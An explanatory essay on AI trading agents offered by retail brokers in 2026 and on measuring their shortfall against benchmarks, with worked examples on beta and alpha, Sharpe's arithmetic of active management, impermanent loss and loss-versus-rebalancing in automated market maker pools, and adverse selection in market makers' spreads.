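# AI trading agents and the gap between their results and their investors' returns

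## What a trading agent is given and how its shortfall is measured

An AI trading agent is software that decides on trades and places them with someone else's money, without the owner approving each one. The agent's principal is the owner of the money, either a person or a firm. Its mandate is what the principal has told it to pursue and avoid, which can be set out in a written prompt, a few account settings or a contract. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now trade for ordinary investors. Other agents quote prices to traders all day, or run pools of cryptocurrency by a fixed formula.

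The principal of such an agent can end up with less money than they would have had from a simple holding, such as an index fund, over the same period. The shortfall may be due to bad luck, lack of skill, or misalignment, meaning that the agent pursued something other than what its principal wanted. Determining the cause requires first measuring the shortfall correctly, which takes more than subtracting one return from another.

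### One account and its mandate

Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father, uses several agents built on Anthropic's model Claude for part of his stock trading, according to a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. Alex scans the market for promising stocks and funds, Sarah checks the open positions before each day's close, and Elena writes a weekly performance report. They work in a separate Robinhood brokerage account, which has so far done better than most of the accounts Edsman runs himself.

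According to Robinhood's (2026) launch statement of 27 May, an agent in such an account can access only the money that the customer has deposited there. The customer gets a notification of every trade, can watch profit and loss live, and can disconnect the agent at any time. The customer writes the agent's mandate. In one of Robinhood's examples, the agent checks a long-term portfolio for too much weight in one sector and rebalances it. In another, it builds a portfolio of AI or semiconductor stocks and keeps shifting it "toward the strongest opportunities". Under the disclosures, the customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders, and Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents that customers connect.

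A mandate like "shift toward the strongest opportunities" doesn't specify how much of the money to keep in cash, how large a drawdown (a fall from the account's highest value so far) the customer will accept, or what to compare the result with. Edsman compares his agents with his other accounts, but both could be trailing an index fund.

Edsman's agents choose positions. A language model reads prices, news and the state of the account, and the software around it sends the resulting orders to a broker. A market maker instead offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, say $99.95 and $100.05, and earns the difference, here ten cents on a $100 share, or 10 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one percent). Its principal is usually a trading firm, and its mandate is to collect that difference repeatedly without building up a large holding. An automated market maker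 is a simpler program that holds two or more assets and trades with anyone at prices set by a formula. Its principals are the liquidity providers, who deposit assets in the pool for a share of its fees. The formula is effectively the whole mandate, and the program cannot depart from it.

### Who uses them in 2026

Brokers opened their platforms to language-model agents within a few months of one another. Moomoo launched its tool on 23 April, according to *Moomoo Joins the Agentic Investing Club, a Month Behind eToro* (Chmiel, 2026). The tool turns a customer's plain-English intentions into orders in the American, Canadian, Hong Kong, Singapore and Japanese markets, and Moomoo presents it as algorithmic trading for people who cannot code. Neil McDonald, who runs Moomoo's American business, forecasts that agents could execute about 20% of the brokerage's trading volume by the end of the year,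 according to the Hindustan Times.

Robinhood followed in May by letting customers connect their own agents, and in late September it added agents to its app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers were to get access, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. A customer can cap how much the agent trades at a time or require it to ask before each transaction, though an agent that must ask is not a trading agent in the sense used here. The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents.

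Many Robinhood customers have opened accounts for trading agents, but most seem to be experimenting with small sums. According to Robinhood figures reported by Roberts, more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts by late September, and agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 transactions per account per day, so the count probably includes requests for data and other calls to the platform as well as trades. A month later, Robinhood's chief executive said these accounts held over $250 million, according to the Chinese translation of the company's earnings call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion customers held on the platform. Divided among 150,000 accounts, it averages roughly $1,700 each, or less if many more customers signed up in October.

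Professionals have mostly given agents less power to place orders. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that human traders think they are far from being replaced by agents, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes more favourable views, but of agents that help human managers analyse investments, risks and portfolio choices at scale. The two positions are largely compatible, since an agent that only analyses cannot lose money by itself. Some retail brokers also stop agents from placing orders on their own. Interactive Brokers connects accounts to Claude but makes the customer review every order, according to The Daily Upside's *Robinhood’s New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*.

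### What to compare the agent with

A passive benchmark is the return that the principal would have had from a simple holding. There is usually more than one candidate. Suppose that Edsman had opened his account with 60% of the money in an index fund and 40% in cash, and that his agents then kept half of it in stocks on average. He could compare their return with:

- an index fund holding all of the money;
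- a mix of half index fund and half cash, which matches the agents' average exposure;
- the 60/40 account he started with, left alone.

The index fund is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to give money to an agent or buy the market. The mix suits someone who wants to know whether the agent chose well, given how much market risk it took. The starting assets make most sense when the principal wanted to own them anyway, as with a liquidity provider who deposits two cryptocurrencies in a pool. The standard measure of a pool's shortfall, impermanent loss, compares the deposit with the same assets held outside the pool.

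These comparisons differ mainly because of exposure, usually written β (beta): how far a portfolio moves when the market moves. A portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to gain 5% when the market gains 10%, and to lose 5% when the market loses 10%. Write r_a for the agent's return after costs, r_b for the benchmark's return and r_f for the return on cash. Then

r_a − r_f = β(r_b − r_f) + α

The left side is what the agent earned above cash. The first term on the right is the part that its exposure accounts for, and α (alpha) is whatever remains. To get the gap between agent and benchmark, subtract (r_b − r_f) from both sides. On the left the two r_f terms cancel, which leaves

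r_a − r_b = (β − 1)(r_b − r_f) + α

The gap therefore has two parts. One comes from holding more or less of the market than the benchmark does, and its sign depends on whether the market beat cash. The other is alpha, the only part that could reflect skill, though it also includes luck.

An agent that always keeps half its money in an index fund and half in cash that earns nothing has a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of zero. When the market gains 20%, the agent gains 10%, and the gap is (0.5 − 1) × 20 = −10 points. When the market falls 20%, the agent loses 10%, and the gap is (0.5 − 1) × (−20) = +10 points. The agent followed the same strategy both times, so the gap alone doesn't show whether AI can beat the market. If cash earns 4%, the agent still trails when the market rises, by 8 points, and still leads when it falls, by 12.

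We can now compare this agent with all three of Edsman's possible benchmarks, assuming that it has a little skill, with an alpha of one percentage point a year, and that cash again returns zero.

| Market return | Agent's return | Gap to index fund | Gap to half-and-half mix | Gap to 60/40 account left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | +11% | −9 points | +1 point | −1 point |
| −20% | −9% | +11 points | +1 point | +3 points |

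Only comparing the agent with the mix leads to the same conclusion in both years, but the other two comparisons are not wrong. Someone who wanted to be fully in the market missed nine points in the good year because the agent was cautious. Whether that counts against the agent depends on its mandate.

The identity is just as useful when an agent appears to have beaten the market. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who let a Claude agent trade a simulated account of $100,000. Over 30 days it returned about 7%, against roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Ignoring a month's interest on cash, a beta of about 1.56 would explain the whole return with no alpha (1.56 × 4.5 ≈ 7). Alpha would be plus 2.5 points if beta was 1, and minus 2 points if beta was 2, in which case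 the agent earned less than its exposure should have. The account had drawdowns of as much as 22%, which suggests a lot of risk, though large bets on single companies can produce such drawdowns as easily as a high beta can. Nesler said that anybody could make money on options by "dumb luck" and put no great weight on the result.

A single period's return cannot separate beta from alpha, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. An analyst who knows the agent's holdings can work out beta from them. Otherwise, the analyst needs returns from many periods and can fit a straight line to the agent's daily returns above cash, plotted against the benchmark's. The slope estimates beta and the intercept estimates average alpha. The fitted line treats beta as constant. If the agent moves in and out of the market and the analyst uses its average beta, alpha will include whatever the agent gained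 or lost by timing those moves.

Alpha also depends on which index is used to represent the market. Robinhood's customer with a conviction about semiconductors has an agent that will trail the S&P 500 badly whenever chip stocks do. Measured against the S&P 500, the agent will have negative alpha in those periods and large positive alpha when chip stocks do well. Most of that alpha disappears when the agent is measured against a semiconductor index, which is a fairer benchmark because the customer chose to bet on semiconductors and the agent only carried out the bet.

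### Sharpe's arithmetic

There is a general reason to expect a shortfall from active trading, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how markets work. William Sharpe's *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) divides everyone who holds securities in a given market into passive investors, who hold every security in proportion to its share of the market, and active investors, who are everyone else. The market's return is the weighted average of the two groups' returns. Before costs, the passive group earns exactly the market's return, so the active group must earn it too.

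For example, in a market worth $100 billion, passive investors might hold $40 billion and active investors $60 billion. If the market gains 10%, or $10 billion, passive investors receive $4 billion and active investors receive the other $6 billion, so both groups earn 10% before costs. One active trader can beat the market only at the expense of other active traders, and all of them pay for research and trading. If passive investing costs 0.1% a year and active trading costs 1%, passive investors earn 9.9% after costs and active investors earn 9% on average.

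A trading agent replaces some of those costs and adds a new one, the charge for using the AI model. Roberts reports that Robinhood is offering one smaller OpenAI model free until the end of the year and charging for the others by the token, the unit of text that models process. The company's executives call the cost negligible for most transactions. But for a $1,700 account, each dollar a month in model charges lowers the annual return by about 0.7 percentage points, so an agent that does a lot of research could cost its owner more than a human fund manager.

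Under this arithmetic, any single agent can still beat the market, and Sharpe says that some active managers can beat the passive alternative even after costs. He adds that they must manage a minority of the active dollars. That is a bit stronger than his proof supports, since 60% of those dollars could beat the market by a point if the other 40% trailed by enough to offset the gain. The arithmetic also does not establish the claim in Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) that most people who trade individual stocks lose money or underperform. The claim may well be true, but it is about the typical trader, and Sharpe's result is about the average dollar.

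It also doesn't settle how AI agents do as a group. They are a small part of the active side, and could in principle win at the expense of the humans or lose to them. Sharpe likewise allows that professional managers can come out ahead if individual investors do badly enough.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, disputes the first step. Sharpe's equality assumes that the market portfolio never changes, whereas in reality companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers change the membership of their indexes. Passive investors therefore have to trade too, and active managers as a group can be worth a positive fee. The objection seems right to me as a matter of logic

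, but it gives no particular reason to expect a retail agent to be among those who collect.

Sharpe's practical advice still holds despite the dispute. He writes that the benchmark should be a feasible alternative that the investor identifies before the period begins. He also notes that people often make the mistake in the half-in-cash example, comparing funds that hold some cash with an all-stock index, which generally beats them badly in rising markets and sometimes loses to them in falling ones. To follow the advice, Edsman would write down an index fund or a particular mix of stocks and cash before Alex places the next trade, and ask Elena to report against it every week.

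## How automated market makers lose ground when prices move

The standard automated market maker is the constant-product pool. The program holds x units of one asset and y units of another, and accepts any trade that keeps their product the same:

xy = k

Anyone who takes out some of the first asset has to put in enough of the second to keep the product at k. For a very small trade, the price of the first asset is y/x units of the second. That price changes only when somebody trades, because the program has no information about prices elsewhere.

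When one of a pool's assets becomes more expensive on a large exchange, the pool keeps offering it at the old price. Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets, buy it from the pool and sell it on the exchange until the two prices match. By then the pool has sold some of the asset that rose. If the price falls instead, they sell the asset to the pool, which ends up with more of it.

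### A price that doubles and comes back

Suppose ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) costs $2,000, and a liquidity provider deposits 1 ETH and 2,000 USDC (a token that tracks the dollar) in a pool that has no other deposits and charges no fee. Then k is 2,000 and the pool's price matches the market's.

ETH now jumps to $4,000 on other exchanges. An arbitrageur buys ETH from the pool until y/x = 4,000. Since xy = 2,000, x = √(2,000/4,000) ≈ 0.707 and y = √(2,000 × 4,000) ≈ 2,828. The arbitrageur takes out 0.293 ETH and pays in 828 USDC, or about $2,828 per ETH. That ETH sells for $1,172 on the market, so the profit is $343.

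The deposit is now worth 0.707 × 4,000 + 2,828 ≈ $5,657. Outside the pool, the same 1 ETH and 2,000 USDC would be worth $6,000. The difference is the arbitrageur's $343, which is an impermanent loss of 5.7%. More generally, if r is the new price divided by the old one, the pool deposit grows by a factor of √r, while the original assets grow by a factor of (1 + r)/2. Dividing the first by the second and subtracting one gives

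impermanent loss = 2√r/(1 + r) − 1

A 10% price rise costs only 0.11%, a doubling 5.7% and a fourfold rise 20%. A halving costs the same as a doubling.

The pool made exactly the trades its formula prescribes, and the provider could read the formula beforehand. An agent can follow its rule perfectly and still earn its principal less than holding the assets would have.

If ETH then falls back to $2,000, a second arbitrageur buys 0.293 ETH on the market for $586, sells it to the pool for 828 USDC, and makes $243. The pool again holds 1 ETH and 2,000 USDC, so r = 1 and the loss is zero, which is why it is called impermanent loss. The two arbitrageurs have still made $586 between them.

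A portfolio that started with the same assets as the pool and made the same two trades at market prices would sell 0.293 ETH at $4,000 and buy it back at $2,000. It would end with 1 ETH and 2,586 USDC, worth $4,586 in total, compared with the pool's $4,000. This $586 gap is called the pool's loss-versus-rebalancing.

Someone who had kept the deposit would also have $4,000, so calling this a loss may seem odd. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the measure, and its latest version (May 2026) illustrates it with a small example. A pool holds one unit of each asset at a price of 1. The price rises to 1.4, then either returns to 1 or goes on to 1.8, with equal probability.

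| Portfolio | Value if the price returns to 1 | Value if it goes on to 1.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assets, held | 2.000 | 2.800 | 2.400 |
| Pool's trades at market prices | 2.062 | 2.738 | 2.400 |
| Pool | 2.000 | 2.683 | 2.342 |

Selling as the price rises is a bet that it will fall back. At market prices the bet is fair, gaining 0.062 if the price returns and losing 0.062 if it keeps rising. The pool sells below market prices, so it only breaks even if the price returns and loses more than 0.062 if it keeps rising.

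### The cost per day, and the fees that cover it

The example used a single jump that doubled the price, but the pool loses money the same way on every small price move. If the price rises from P by a small amount dP, the pool sells a small quantity dx at an average price of about P + dP/2. The market price is already P + dP, so the pool gets dP/2 too little per unit and loses dx·dP/2.

In a constant-product pool, x = √(k/P), so a small move dP makes the pool sell dx = ½√k·P^(−3/2)·dP. That makes the loss ¼√k·P^(−3/2)·(dP)². If σ is the asset's volatility, meaning the standard deviation of its percentage price changes over a day, then (dP)² averages σ²P² per day. The pool's total value is 2√(kP). Dividing the loss by that value leaves

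loss-versus-rebalancing per day = σ²/8 of the pool's value

At a daily volatility of 5%, the loss is 0.0025/8, or about 3.1 basis points a day. On a $10,000 deposit, that is just over $3 a day, or about 11% of the deposit over a year if the volatility lasts. Because the loss depends on the square of σ, doubling the volatility quadruples the loss. It is the same whether the price rises or falls.

Fees have to make up for this loss. A pool that charges 0.30% earns 3.1 basis points of its value when trading volume equals about 10% of that value. That volume has to come from uninformed traders, who trade for their own reasons and have no special knowledge of the next price move. At 10% volatility, they would have to trade about 42% of the pool's value every day, and at 5% volatility with a 0.05% fee, about 63%.

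These thresholds are on the high side, because they assume that arbitrageurs pay no fee. In practice an arbitrageur who has to pay 0.30% will wait until the pool's price is off by more than 0.30%. Ghasemlu (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers*, takes a formula from follow-up work by three of the inventors of loss-versus-rebalancing, in which the fraction of the loss that remains is

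1 / (1 + f√(2λ/σ²))

Here f is the fee and λ is the number of blocks (batches of transactions) the blockchain processes per day. With a block every twelve seconds, as on Ethereum, and 5% daily volatility, a 0.30% fee leaves about 12% of the loss and a 0.05% fee leaves about 45%. The break-even daily volume then drops to roughly 1.3% of the pool at the higher fee and 28% at the lower fee.

The formula assumes that prices move continuously. When the price jumps suddenly, the fee offsets little of the loss. On the doubling from $2,000 to $4,000, a 0.30% fee would have recovered only about $2.50 of the $343 loss.

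### Market exposure and everything else

A constant-product pool always keeps half its value in each asset. That makes it a close relative of the agent that holds half its money in an index fund and half in cash, and its result can be split in much the same way. Milionis and colleagues prove that a provider's profit over any period is

profit = (gains and losses on the ETH held) + (fees − loss-versus-rebalancing)

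They compare the first part to beta and the second to alpha. Anyone can obtain the first part on an ordinary exchange by copying the pool's ETH holdings. The second comes from running a market and can be positive or negative.

They then measured both parts in the ETH–USDC pool on Uniswap v2, the version of the Uniswap exchange that uses plain constant-product pools, from August 2021 to July 2022. For each minute, they multiplied the pool's ETH holding by the change in ETH's price on the exchange Binance and subtracted the result from the providers' profit. Before the subtraction, providers had an average return of −6.2% a year with a standard deviation of 42%. Afterwards, the return was +9.0% with a standard deviation of 0.39%. ETH's price accounted for 99.991% of the variance in providers' returns, and fees and arbitrage together accounted for 0.009%.

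Market making matters even though it explains little of the variance in returns. Variance measures how much returns fluctuate, and a steady gain of nine percentage points a year is still large. The providers in this pool earned a good return from making a market but lost money overall because they owned ETH in a bad year. Their raw returns alone don't show the market-making gain. The sample is one pool in one year, and the 9% leaves out the cost of hedging the ETH exposure by betting against ETH.

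Milionis and colleagues use these results to argue against impermanent loss as a measure, partly because it doesn't add up over time. In the example where the price rises from $2,000 to $4,000 and returns, the loss on the way up is $343. The loss on the way down, measured from $4,000, is $243. Over the whole trip, however, the impermanent loss is zero. For the same reason, two analysts who choose different starting dates can disagree about whether the pool gained or lost in the same week.

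Impermanent loss also depends only on the first and last price, not the path between them, and it combines losses from trading at bad prices with the effect of changing how much ETH the provider holds. Suppose ETH had paused at $2,828 on its way to $4,000, long enough for arbitrageurs to trade at that price. The impermanent loss would still be $343, but arbitrageurs would have made only $157 of it. The provider would have missed the other $186 by owning less ETH as the price rose from $2,828 to $4,000, and a portfolio making the same trades at market prices would have missed it too.

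They propose to fix this by restarting the comparison at short intervals and adding up the losses, which gives loss-versus-rebalancing. They think some published studies of "impermanent loss" already do this while others use a fixed starting date, so the label covers two quite different quantities. In their data, the comparison with a fixed starting date gave a return of +17.5% a year with a standard deviation of 27%, nearly as noisy as the raw returns.

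The argument is convincing for research on how well pools make markets, but weaker for an individual provider who wanted to own the ETH anyway and does no hedging, because her gain or loss compared with holding is the fees minus the impermanent loss. Milionis and colleagues accept that no measure is best for every purpose. The provider can use loss-versus-rebalancing to check whether the fees covered the losses from the pool's bad prices, and impermanent loss to see how depositing affected her wealth.

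Willetts and Harrington (2024), in *Rebalancing-versus-Rebalancing*, raise a different objection: nobody can own the benchmark, because it trades continuously with no fees and no gap between buying and selling prices. They replace it with a portfolio that pays both costs. They simulate pools of bitcoin, ETH and the dollar token DAI on Binance prices from January 2021 to June 2024, including 1,600 variants of a strategy that shifts the pool's weights towards assets that have been rising. The pools often beat the portfolio, even when only arbitrageurs traded with them. When they didn't, it was mostly because the portfolio paid exchange fees below about two basis points, which the researchers associate with trading around $100 million a month.

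Willetts and Harrington reject fixed weights as an overall strategy for liquidity providers ("Absolutely not"). They have an interest in that conclusion, since they work on QuantAMM, which develops pools whose weights shift, and their paper mentions a patent filing. They also caution that a pool can carry out a bad strategy efficiently.

A rough calculation shows how much their objection matters. A portfolio that copies a constant-product pool has to trade about 0.25% of its value for each 1% move in the price. With 5% daily volatility and an exchange fee of 10 basis points, copying the pool every minute would cost about 3.8 basis points a day, more than the 3.1 it is supposed to save. Copying it every hour would cost about half a basis point. But hourly copying left more risk in the Uniswap data, with a standard deviation of 0.90% a year, against 0.39% for copying by the minute. So a provider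 can't match the benchmark perfectly, but one who can trade cheaply could get most of the saving.

### Narrower price ranges

A constant-product pool can trade at any price from zero to infinity, so most of the money in it is idle at any given moment. Uniswap v3 introduced concentrated liquidity, which lets providers choose a price range. While the price stays in that range, a deposit earns fees and trades like a much larger ordinary deposit. If the price leaves the range, the deposit earns nothing and consists entirely of one asset, which is ETH if the price has fallen below the range and USDC if it has risen above.

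Milionis and colleagues show that a position limited to a price range loses as many dollars to arbitrage as a full-range position offering the same depth of trading, but ties up less money. Its loss per dollar invested is therefore larger, and grows without limit as the range narrows. For a range from P/g to P × g around the current price P, their formulas imply that the loss per dollar is 1/(1 − 1/√g) times that of a full-range position. This is about 21 times for a range extending about 10% on either side of the price (g = 1.1), and about 200 times for a range extending about 1% on either side.

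Suppose a liquidity provider puts 1 ETH and 2,000 USDC into a range from $1,818 to $2,200 when ETH is at $2,000. If ETH rises to $2,200, the position consists entirely of about 4,098 USDC, while the original assets would have been worth $4,200. The provider has lost 2.4% compared with holding the assets, whereas the loss in a full-range pool would have been 0.11%. At 5% daily volatility, the running cost inside the range is about 67 basis points a day, and a price that moves at random leaves the range in under four days on average.

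Fee income goes up by the same multiplier while the price is in range, so concentrating a deposit doesn't improve the ratio of fees to arbitrage losses. If a pool's fees are too low to cover its losses, a narrow range loses money faster. Concentration does make the provider's decisions matter more, because somebody has to decide when to move the range. Some providers do this by hand, and others leave it to software, including learned systems.

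Most liquidity providers don't seem to come out ahead. Urusov, Berezovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Liquidity provision in CLMMs*, reconstructed the positions of 32,816 providers in four ETH–USDC pools on the blockchain Base between September 2024 and July 2025. Only 15.7% made a profit, and they often closed positions well before the price had crossed the range. However, the study compares what a provider took out with what she put in, at the prices of each date, so a fall in the price of ETH counts as a loss even if the pool performed well. It also counts only closed positions. The 15.7% figure therefore doesn't show how many providers would have done better by holding their tokens.

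### Who bears the loss inside a pool

Pool-wide averages also hide differences between providers. Because trades on a blockchain happen one after another, a fast provider can add money just before a large trade, take a share of the fee, and withdraw right afterwards. Providers who leave their money in place have to split that fee with the newcomer, then face the next arbitrageur without the newcomer to share the loss. All market makers face adverse selection, which is the loss to better-informed traders, but here some providers can avoid it.

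Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All LPs Are Equal*, measured the difference in large Uniswap pools on the Ethereum, Arbitrum and Base blockchains from February to November 2025. For each trade, they calculated a markout, which is the value of what the trader paid into the pool, including the fee, minus the value of what the trader took out, both at Binance prices 15 seconds later. A positive markout means the pool gained on the trade.

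To separate the two kinds of provider, they counted money as active if the same address added and withdrew it within 20 seconds, and as passive otherwise. They matched each withdrawal with the latest addition, and divided each trade's markout between active and passive money in proportion. As a check, they calculated the markout of an imaginary provider who covers the full price range with a tiny deposit, which doesn't require guessing who is active.

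The table shows some of the results in basis points of trading volume. On v3 and v4, providers choose ranges; on v2 they can't.

| Pool | Fee | Whole pool | Passive providers | 95% interval for passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 USDC–ETH, Ethereum | 0.30% | +9.32 | +9.32 | +3.23 to +15.41 |
| v3 USDC–ETH, Ethereum | 0.05% | −1.15 | −1.51 | −2.00 to −1.02 |
| v3 USDT–ETH, Ethereum | 0.05% | −0.91 | −1.31 | −4.42 to +1.80 |
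| v3 USDC–bitcoin, Ethereum | 0.05% | +0.05 | −0.41 | −5.49 to +4.67 |
| v3 USDC–ETH, Arbitrum | 0.05% | −0.73 | −0.77 | −6.08 to +4.54 |
| v3 USDT–bitcoin, Ethereum | 0.30% | +2.71 | +2.52 | +0.51 to +4.53 |
| v4 USDC–ETH, Ethereum | 0.05% | −3.03 | −3.07 | −3.99 to −2.15 |

(USDT is another dollar token, and the bitcoin here is a token that stands for bitcoin on Ethereum.)

Sadeghi and colleagues found no quick additions and withdrawals of liquidity in the v2 pools, so the two columns agree. In the v3 pool in the second row, providers together lost about $5.4 million over the ten months, and passive providers lost roughly a third more per dollar of trading than the average. The gap is widest on Ethereum. It is mostly close to zero on Arbitrum and Base, possibly because of their much shorter block times, though the study doesn't separate that from other differences between the chains.

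The losses in the largest low-fee pools seem well supported, but the gap is less certain. In 11 of the 17 v3 pools, the interval for passive providers includes zero, so the data don't show whether they gained or lost. In one v4 pool on Base, passive providers did better than the average. The imaginary provider's result usually has the same sign as that of the real passive providers, but is often worse. The method misses anyone who spreads a strategy over several addresses or stays longer than 20 seconds, so it probably counts some skilled providers as passive. Four of the five researchers are affiliated with Uniswap Labs, though the result does not reflect well on Uniswap.

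In all four v3 pairs on Ethereum that offer both fee levels, passive providers did better in the 0.30% pool than in the 0.05% pool, as one would expect if a higher fee keeps arbitrageurs away. In v4, they did better at the higher fee in only two of four pairs.

### Higher fees, auctions and rebates

If the loss grows with the square of volatility, a fixed fee will be too low on volatile days and possibly too high on calm ones. Uniswap v4 allows pools to adjust their fees automatically. In Ghasemlu's model, where a higher fee drives away uninformed traders as well as arbitrageurs, the best fee rises with volatility, from about 27 basis points at 30% annual volatility to 47 at 80%.

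He then simulated 6,000 volatility paths, each a year and a half long, and measured annual growth relative to the frictionless benchmark. With a fixed fee of 5 basis points, growth was 140 basis points below the benchmark. It was 29 basis points above the benchmark with a fixed fee of 30 basis points, 31 above with the best fixed fee (37 basis points), and 37 above with the optimal changing fee.

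Getting the fixed fee roughly right was worth far more than making it flexible. The changing fee was also bound to win on every path, because Ghasemlu tests it in the same model he derived it from. A real pool would have to estimate volatility and demand, and pay for each fee change. At nine dollars per change on a $10 million pool, constant updating cost about 4.5 basis points a year, nearly all of the changing fee's advantage, although skipping small changes recovered most of that. Ghasemlu also warns that the volatility figure should come from outside the pool, because a trader could otherwise manipulate the pool's own price to get a better fee.

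Another approach is to let the arbitrage happen and charge for it. Milionis and colleagues describe designs in which one trader gets the right to trade first in every block, or to trade without a fee, which is worth roughly the arbitrage profit. If the pool auctions that right for a few weeks at a time, bidders should offer about what they expect to earn, and the pool can pass the money on to its providers. In the example where ETH doubles and then returns to its starting price, a bidder who foresaw the moves would have paid up to $586. The auction only works this well if several capable traders compete, since a lone bidder has no reason to offer the full value. A third design feeds the outside price into the pool so that its quotes are never out of date. This could remove most of the loss, but it exposes the pool to anyone who can corrupt the price feed.

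All of these could work as intended and still leave providers no richer. Ma and Crapis (2024), in *The Cost of Permissionless Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers*, study what happens when anyone can deposit and the pool divides its fees in proportion to deposits. Each provider then has a reason to add money for a larger share of the fees, which exposes more capital to arbitrage.

In a simplified version of the model, traders pay a pool $100,000 a year in fees, whatever its size. Ten identical providers share the pool, and each dollar they deposit loses 10 cents a year to arbitrage. Each provider adds money until another dollar would no longer increase its own profit, which happens when total deposits reach $900,000. Arbitrage losses then take $90,000 of the fees, leaving the providers $10,000 in total.

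If the pool refunds half of all arbitrage losses, a dollar of deposits costs 5 cents, so the providers deposit $1.8 million. Their losses are again $90,000 and they again keep $10,000. In the full model, Ma and Crapis include the return that providers could earn elsewhere and traders who trade more when the pool is deeper. Total profit still equals the fees from the fixed demand divided by the number of providers, with no term for arbitrage losses. The refund benefits the traders, who get better prices from a deeper pool.

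The result requires that some traders use the pool regardless of price, that the trading an extra dollar of deposits attracts from everyone else brings in less than that dollar costs, and that providers respond fully to the better terms. The model has providers choose their deposits afresh under each set of rules, so it leaves out the transition between them. Providers already in a pool would presumably gain from a refund until enough new money arrived to compete the gain away, and Ma and Crapis have no data on how long that would take.

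## How quote-setting agents lose to better-informed traders

A pool has to trade at whatever price its formula gives. A market maker on an ordinary exchange sets its own bid (the price at which it buys) and ask (the price at which it sells), and can change them at any time. It still faces adverse selection, because it can't tell why somebody wants to trade. If a trader buys because she knows the price is about to rise, the market maker loses money and has to recover it from other traders.

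### The break-even spread

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out how far apart a market maker's bid and ask prices have to be. They assume that competition drives the market maker's expected profit to zero and that holding shares costs it nothing, so the whole gap comes from adverse selection.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability, and 20% of traders know which. Informed traders buy if the answer is $101 and sell if it is $99. The others buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $101, then 60% of orders are to buy: the informed 20%, plus half of the remaining 80%. If it is worth $99, only 40% are. So when a buy order arrives, there is a 60% chance that the share is worth $101, and its expected value is

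0.6 × 101 + 0.4 × 99 = $100.20

A market maker that asks $100.20 breaks even on its sales. Four out of five buyers are uninformed and each pay 20 cents more than the share's average value of $100, so the market maker earns 80 cents from them. It loses the same amount to the fifth, who knows the share is worth $101 and buys it for $100.20. By the same reasoning, the break-even bid is $99.80.

If the proportion of informed traders rises to 50%, a buy order means a 75% chance that the share is worth $101, and the fair ask is $100.50. An agent that still asks $100.20 loses an average of 30 cents per sale. The agent may take a while to notice, because each sale either gains $1.20 or loses 80 cents. If it sells many different shares like this one, it needs roughly 40 sales before the average loss is two standard errors from zero, and by then it has lost about $12.

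Each order also gives information about the share's value. If 20% of traders are informed, then after one purchase at $100.20 the fair bid for the next trade is $100.00 and the fair ask is $100.38. An agent that leaves its ask at $100.20 will lose 18 cents on average if the next trader also buys.

The market maker in Glosten and Milgrom's model knows how many traders are informed, but a real agent has to estimate this. Widening the spread can also drive away so many uninformed traders that the market maker can't break even at any price, and trading stops. The market maker then learns nothing from new orders, so the market stays closed until the information comes out some other way or the informed traders leave.

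### What an extra second costs

Traders can use public information alone to gain an advantage over a market maker. Glosten and Milgrom count as informed those who are merely better at processing public information, and a trader who sees a public price change before the market maker updates its quote has the same advantage.

An automated market maker on Ethereum is an extreme case, because its quote can stand unchanged for the roughly twelve seconds between blocks. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, calculated what that delay costs. In their model, a market maker sets its bid and ask a distance s below and above the current price, and can't change them until the next chance to trade. If θ is the informed share of potential orders and Z is the price change in the meantime, the market maker breaks even when

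(1 − θ)s = θ × average of max(|Z| − s, 0)

The left side is what uninformed traders pay. The right side is the loss to informed traders, who trade only when the price has moved by more than s. If every price change doubles, s has to double too, so an agent that leaves s unchanged charges half of what it needs.

Adadurov and colleagues applied the formula to ETH prices on Binance from June to August 2026. The table shows the break-even s, in basis points, if half of potential orders are informed.

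| ETH's price change over the previous minute | Quote stands for 12 seconds | Quote stands for 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| More than 0.1% | 2.75 | 0.59 |

These spreads are calculated from real prices, but the researchers couldn't measure the informed share, so the 50% is an assumption. Their tightest upper bound is about 26%, which would make all four spreads smaller. The ratios between the spreads are still informative. A market maker that keeps its calm-market spread when prices start moving charges about a third of what it needs.

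The price moved by an average of 0.29 basis points over one second and 1.88 over twelve. The eleven extra seconds therefore added an average of about 0.14 basis points each, or $14 on a $1 million order from an informed trader, before counting the spread. Ethereum occasionally misses a block for reasons unrelated to the market, which leaves quotes standing for 24 or 36 seconds. Using those gaps, the researchers estimated that doubling a quote's age increases the price change it has missed by about 37%. The missed price change therefore grows fastest in the first few seconds, and a thirteenth second adds only about 4%.

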